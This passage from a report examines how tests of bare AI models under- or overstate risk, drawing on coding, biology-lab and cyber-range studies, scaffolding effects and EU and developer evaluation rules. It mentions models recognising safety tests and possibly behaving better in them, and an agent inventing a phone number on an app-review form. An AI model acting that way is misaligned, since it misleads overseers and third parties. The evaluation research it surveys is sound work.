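| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose somewhat, but their total use did not. The study is observational and leaves out software that companies write for themselves.

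Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

A simple formula with this elasticity shows what it implies. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1, and suppose that they count equally:

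Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code X raises finished output Y by 21%. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because people cannot review it any faster. Extra reviewing helps more when there is more code. Doubling the amount of reviewing H raises output by 21% when X is 1, and by 100% when code is practically unlimited.

Strong complementarity therefore implies disappointing gains now and a large reward for whoever removes the bottleneck. A tool that took over most of the reviewing would release the gains that have built up since code became easy to produce. Criminals have similar bottlenecks, such as the checking the 2025 espionage group had to do.

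The same problem affects forecasts of how far AI can automate its own development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmark scores are rising quickly, but that it is unclear how much faster researchers become, because models are hard to fit into real work.

### Written virology and laboratory work

In biology, the gap between test and use may be even wider. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models also did better on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet, and better than experts.

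Righetti also helped run a trial to test whether this carries over to a laboratory. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

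Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three tasks. On the cell-growing task alone, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good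 evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one.

The results only partly support the conclusion that the novices lacked hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy, and people usually learn both from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded in growing them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so video demonstrations may have replaced some of the mentoring. Physical skill in this case looks like a complement that people can acquire in weeks, given a laboratory and repeated attempts.

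Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, partly for reasons unrelated to manual skill. They had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, and the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Better models or specialised software could correct such errors. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a newer system trained on genetic data and protocols, which makes far fewer of these mistakes. They warn against treating their result as a worst case or as an estimate of what models could do with better tools.

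The participants may also have used the models poorly. Two-fifths of those with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped diagnose a failed experiment. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped.

Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. The lack of a laboratory could remain a barrier for someone working in secret long after models stop making mistakes about sequences.

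We can learn little from this about trained teams, the subject of Anthropic's CB-2 threat model. An expert can recognise a wrong sequence, ask a better question and act on a correct answer, so high scores on written questions may overstate how much a model helps novices but still be a reasonable guide to how much it helps experts. Righetti thinks trials with experts are essential but much harder to run, partly because success at new research is hard to define.

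Even a proven benefit in the laboratory would not raise the risk of an outbreak in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from models. This estimate is a judgement, but it allows for everything else an attacker would need, including the wish to attack.

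### Networks that nobody defends

AISI tests hacking on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break through in many linked steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI reports that a later version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

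These ranges are easier than many real networks. The attack starts with the intruder already inside, no security staff watch for intruders, the network lacks much of the usual defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alert. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but that these tests could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

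Over a long attack, even a small risk of detection adds up. If each of the 32 steps had a 2% chance of alerting a defender who then ended the attack, a 60% success rate would fall to about 31%. With a 5% chance per step, it would fall to about 12%. The real drop could be smaller, because a model with a reason to avoid detection might act more carefully.

The same tests also understated the risk in some ways. AISI used a simple scaffold and limited each run to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit. Because the range had no defenders, we can't tell whether the tests overstated or understated the overall risk to a well-protected company. For a small firm with no security staff, the missing defenders hardly matter, so the tests more likely understated the risk.

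AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

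Some earlier reservations still apply. According to Thesis9, no security team was watching this network either, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that protect the public version. But the objection that models had beaten only weakly secured networks, which was reasonable in April, was much weaker by December.

Attacks increased later than the scores did. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced that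 it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

These attackers exploited no new weaknesses and seem to have gained mainly in speed, scale and persistence. This sequence fits the economic theory well. For several months, the April scores were a poor guide to the number of attacks, and then the complements spread. These agency reports gave no figures, so the size of the rise is unknown.

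### Question format and safety scores

The risk of a deployed system also depends on how its model tends to behave, which developers often test on the bare model before releasing it in scaffolds. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models questions about social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds: a simple loop, a group of agents, and a "map-reduce" scaffold that splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers. The study scored 60,112 answers.

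The loop and the group of agents each changed the average safety score by less than a percentage point, but map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. This appears to be partly because map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions. The copies then answered an open question, and a final step turned their answers back into a choice.

Changing the question format alone made a larger difference than most scaffolds did. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, scores were 4.8 points higher for bias and 19.6 points higher for sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge test used for comparison. Multiple-choice exams may therefore overstate the knowledge a model shows when users ask it open questions. The two formats also used different scoring methods, which could account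 for some of each gap.

Averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6's score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4's 18.8 points better. A safety test of a bare model can therefore err in either direction, and no single correction would suit both models. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software, which could have affected that model's results, but the main finding about map-reduce held when Opus 4.6 was excluded. The study did not cover dangerous capabilities.

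A model that recognises a safety test may also behave better in it than it would in use, which would make the model look safer than it is. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment from November 2026 with 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake. If they behave better in the safety tests as a result, evaluations would underestimate risk even further.

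### What sets the direction of the error

A bare model's score can underestimate how many tasks a system can complete and also overestimate how often it leads to harm. Suppose that a bare model completes 40% of the tasks in a test and would complete 80% with ordinary tools, but that only a tenth of completed tasks lead to harm, because the attacker still needs equipment or gets caught. The rate of harm is then 8%. The bare score is half the system's true completion rate and five times the rate of harm. These errors do not cancel, and someone who corrected only the overestimate of harm would be badly surprised if the remaining obstacles disappeared.

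A score is most likely to overstate what happens in use today when the test stops well before the harm, or supplies something users lack, such as expert questions, free access to a network or a stocked laboratory. The score is most likely to be too low when passing the test is nearly the same as causing the harm and users have better tools than the testers. Growing a pathogen is much closer to the first case, at least for an amateur, while breaking into a poorly defended server comes close to the second.

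The answer also depends on the users. Typical developers in METR's second trial gained between nothing and about a fifth. At Anthropic, by contrast, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents more than double the productivity of individual researchers there. Merged code is an imperfect measure, as the study of releases shows, but people who know the tools well and have reorganised their work around them may gain far more than the average user.

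Those few users can determine whether catastrophic harm occurs. If 95 of 100 would-be attackers each have a 0.1% chance of success and the other five each have a 10% chance, the five account for about 84% of the expected successes. A model that doubles the five attackers' chances and does nothing for the rest raises the expected number of successes from about 0.6 to 1.1. The average attacker's chance rises by only half a percentage point, which a trial with 153 randomly recruited novices could not detect.

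How long a score remains too high depends on what is missing. Estimates of AI's effect on software developers went from a slowdown to a probable speed-up within about a year, as models and tools improved. Hacking frameworks spread within months. Access to laboratories, equipment and trained staff will probably spread much more slowly. Premise 5 is therefore often false for average users at release, especially in biology. It is most plausible for skilled attackers on computer networks, and becomes more plausible the longer a model stays in use.

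## How evaluators and regulators allow for what is added later

According to premise 4, evaluations leave out complements that users will have. Evaluators can usually include complements that already exist on the day of the test, if they know about them. For complements that nobody has invented yet, they can only forecast, leave a margin or test again later. Premise 4 could therefore be false for existing complements and still true for future ones.

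### Tests in academic papers

Tests of bare models are probably most common in academic research. In academic papers, Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which only differences between models are meaningful. That gap is nearly a full generation, since four pairs of models one major generation apart, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, differ by about 12 points on average.

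The size of this gap depends heavily on an assumption about dates. Of the 4,766 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse in full, fewer than a fifth give the date of the tests. Where they had no date, they generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers that give a usable date and test a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may not be typical, because medical researchers give dates much more often than researchers who study coding.

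Only 5.6% of full-text papers on models that can use tools disclose whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers disclose every setting that applies to their model. Some researchers may have used tools without mentioning them, but they would normally describe an elaborate scaffold. Where tools aren't mentioned, then, most tests were probably of bare models or something close to them.

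Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how omissions might compound. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, including a weaker scaffold and no tools, to calculate a score of 9.9%, which nobody has measured. Only three of the nine steps come from direct comparisons on that benchmark, and each of those also involves a change of model. They treat the losses as independent, although one setting can partly make up for another. The general arithmetic is sound, since nine successive losses of 10% leave only 39% of the original score.

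They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting how researchers set up a test. Completing it would take authors very little effort, and readers would know when tools were missing, but the model would still be tested without them. Developers don't usually base release decisions on these papers, so the papers do little to support premise 4 for safety decisions. The papers could still mislead a doctor or an official who wants to know what AI can do.

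### What the leading developers commit to

The leading developers test more than bare models, so the strong version of premise 4 is false for them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation methods reported by eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists flexible token limits in hacking tests and, in some weapons tests, scoring that counts a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeds.

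Developers haven't always met their own standards. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It considered a substantial underestimate unlikely. Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late so that its teams could improve their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

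The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is less specific about tests. Its main sections set no minimum standard of elicitation and no numerical safety buffer. Anthropic says it can't yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with evidence about the capabilities and safeguards of all its publicly deployed models, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A new scaffold for an old model would not trigger a separate analysis and would have to wait for the next regular report.

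The policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons does take complements into account. It concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading programmes. Evaluators therefore know roughly what money and skills to assume, which they could not learn from a score on a set of questions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes OpenAI as treating any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on its capability. This fits awkwardly with OpenAI's later description of its maximum-effort tests as a way to find upper bounds. OpenAI plans to combine less resource-intensive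 "Scalable Evaluations" with rarer and more rigorous "Deep Dives". The scalable tests should be easier to repeat when new tools appear, but are also more likely to miss what a skilled user could achieve.

### The European Union's code of practice

The most detailed official rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission describes the code as voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following it or in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

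The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter concerns models rather than systems, but companies that sign the code agree to consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the detailed rules on elicitation. Evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art methods and match two things:

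- the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study
- the scaffolds and tools that the company expects people to use with the model, judging by its own plans and by known uses of similar models

They also need enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix software faults that would lower the scores. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company following these rules could not rely on testing the bare model if it planned to sell the model inside a coding agent.

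However, companies write the misuse scenarios themselves, so they also decide how skilled a misuser evaluators should match. The code is more specific about model theft, where companies must consider outside attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. A similar description of misusers would make it easier to check whether an evaluator had tried hard enough.

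The code also addresses complements that arrive after the test. Companies must apply a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation and for later improvements in capability, but the code gives no figure for it. They must update their report to the EU's AI Office if new tools, more computing power or new uses materially undermine their case that the risk is acceptable. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, unless nothing relevant about the model has changed or they will release a more capable one within a month.

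The six-monthly rule may miss weaker models, which gained the most when strong models wrote scaffolds for them. Once a company has released several better models, an older one may no longer count among its most capable and so may drop out of the regular updates. The company would still have to act on a material change to the older model, but only if it learned of the change.

### Complements that exist at the time of the test

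An evaluator can account for existing scaffolds by testing the model in several good ones and using the best result. This takes engineering work, and a scaffold built for last year's model may limit this year's. Trying many scaffolds can also inflate the score. If ten scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score will be about 6 points too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring its performance on another.

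The UK AI Security Institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, in the form of a checklist. Under it, researchers establish a proper baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They check that information from the test has not leaked into the material they use to improve the model's performance. They also look for obvious failures, such as the model using a tool wrongly, and report the changes that did not help so that colleagues need not repeat them.

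AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Evaluators can use a checklist to prevent careless mistakes, but not to find out that a much better scaffold is possible. Still, the use of elicitation seems to be spreading. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, includes elicitation experiments as a step in running an evaluation.

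Evaluators can account for computing power, another existing complement, by reporting a curve of scores over several token budgets. Readers can then choose the budget that fits the attacker they have in mind. The main drawback is the extra runs. The curve also describes only one scaffold, and a better scaffold could raise the curve or change its shape.

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose a less standardised kind of test, the open-world evaluation, in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a check that the user is human. The researchers then read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score.

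Their own first test was to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the program, sign it, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through the review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. It also made up a phone number for the review. The test cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on developing the app, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

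A test like this includes complements that benchmarks usually leave out, such as live websites and occasional human help. It can give early warning of an ability that today works only under favourable conditions. But one success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, and human help makes it harder to tell what the agent did itself. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention and, where feasible, reporting the success rate per dollar spent. Larger tests can be expensive. An experiment in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, cost about $20,000.

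Open-world evaluations are harder to use for dangerous abilities. A researcher can publish a harmless app but can't release a pathogen or attack a company that hasn't agreed to it. The nearest equivalents are tests on systems whose owners have consented, such as AISI's search for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform. In biology, evaluators have to stop well before anyone could be harmed, so they will still depend on proxy tasks.

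### Complements that nobody has invented yet

Even a perfect test of a model with today's tools cannot measure what the model could do with tools developed later. A safety buffer allows for this by setting the test score that triggers protective measures below the level judged dangerous.

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can score 60% on some test with the tools its users have. New complements raise an existing model's score by 2 points a month. Evaluators retest the model every six months, and safeguards take a month to put in place after a failed test. The score could therefore rise by 14 points in the seven months before the safeguards were ready. The evaluators also allow 4 points for noise, so they have to set the threshold for failing at 60 − 14 − 4 = 42%.

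| Months between tests | Possible rise before safeguards are ready | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 points | 48% |
| 6 | 14 points | 42% |
| 12 | 26 points | 30% |

Frequent retesting allows a smaller buffer, so a model that scores 45% passes if the next test is three months away but needs safeguards now if the next test is six months away. But if rushed evaluators score the model 6 points lower than they otherwise would, the three-month pass mark also has to fall to 42%, and the extra testing has no benefit. Anthropic's decision to lengthen the interval between its tests suggests that this trade-off occurs in practice.

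The calculation depends on the assumed rise of 2 points a month. If the real figure is half a point, the model that scored 45% will reach 48.5% after seven months, and early safeguards will have been unnecessary. If it is 4 points, the model will reach 73%. Researchers who looked for a trend in the gains from post-training enhancements concluded that they had too little data, so evaluators have little basis for choosing the figure.

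Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin measured by how much a model would be scaled up rather than by its score. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic conceded that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer, and that it had no technique for predicting a buffer with confidence. It relied on rough predictions and observation instead. A sixfold buffer may also be fairly small. Most techniques in the survey of post-training enhancements had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, so a single new technique might use up nearly all of the buffer, although the survey's estimates of these gains are probably too high.

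Barnett and Thiergart describe two other ways a buffer can fail, both involving warning signs, the less dangerous abilities that evaluators expect to see first. If the step from the warning sign to the dangerous ability is smaller than expected, a model may gain the dangerous ability before the next scheduled test. The two abilities may also appear together, which could happen if a better elicitation method improves both at once. For example, a scaffold that helps a model keep track of a long plan might turn a model that fails at the early stages of a network attack into one that completes the whole attack. A larger buffer helps with the first problem but does little for the second, because evaluators may have no warning score to act on.

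Retesting replaces some of this guesswork with measurement. Evaluators can retest after a fixed time or after a notable improvement in the available tools. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce but may miss an advance that comes soon after a test. Retesting after improvements responds faster if someone watches for them and can tell which ones matter. The EU code combines the two approaches. A bad result can lead to new safeguards if a company hosts the model, but if the weights are public, it serves mainly as a warning to everyone else.

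Watching how people use a model can reveal complements that evaluators did not think of. The code's examples include monitoring software repositories, known malware and public forums, rewarding people who report faults, and analysing usage records in ways that protect privacy. Companies must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable versions and to those with the fewest safeguards, except for models that are no riskier than an earlier one. This access makes it more likely that someone outside the company will discover a better scaffold before a criminal does. But signs of misuse often appear only after it has begun, and a company can't watch private copies of a model.

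AISI has suggested that elicitation could also help with forecasting, because what evaluators get from a current model after months of work may be roughly what ordinary users will get from a later one. AISI calls this promising but has not shown how accurate such forecasts are. They may work better for planning and self-checking, which developers can train into their next model, than for access to new outside systems.

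### Whether a low score can clear a model

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations give only lower bounds on what a model can do, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its best performance. A model that fails a whole task may also be partly competent at each part of the task, and instructions or examples in its prompt might supply what it lacks. Evaluators can't easily predict when this will happen.

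They are less pessimistic about misuse of an existing model. If evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, their failure to find any is useful evidence. Evaluators have some advantages over amateurs, such as versions of the model that don't refuse and permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. But a state may match or exceed the evaluators' skill, and its abilities are mostly secret. If someone steals the model or its developer publishes the weights, attackers have nearly the same advantages as the evaluators, and much more time.

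If a low score never shows that a model is safe, and the margin has to cover anything someone might invent, no model could pass. Harmless models would fail along with dangerous ones, and defenders would lose tools that help them find weaknesses. The EU code therefore says that the scrutiny of a risk should be proportionate to it, although it also calls for precaution where scientific data are incomplete.

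Anthropic makes a related argument about competition. If one developer paused to add safety measures while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic would lose business by pausing, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Every developer could use the same argument as an excuse, so it is a better reason for rules that bind all developers than for any one of them to use a smaller margin.

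The objection to large margins is strongest when failing the test means cancelling the release. Often, a developer can instead release the model with filters, monitoring or restricted access, as Anthropic did with models that had not clearly crossed its first biological threshold. A false alarm then causes legitimate users some inconvenience but does not deprive everyone of the model, so developers can reasonably accept more false alarms.

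The margin should also depend on whether the developer can correct a mistake. In the worked example, a hosted model needs to stay safe only until the next test, plus the month it takes to add safeguards, but a model with public weights must stay safe for as long as people use it. At 2 points a month, its score would rise by 72 points in three years, so even a model that scored zero would fail. Gains would probably slow well before then, because a scaffold can't supply all the reasoning that a weak model lacks, but nobody knows how soon.

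Evaluators could measure how much later additions improve a model by rerunning the original tests on models released one, two and three years ago, using current scaffolds and budgets. The models themselves would be unchanged, so any improvement beyond chance would come from what people had added since. These tests would cost little for older models with public weights, and regulators could use the measured rate of improvement to set a margin for later additions.
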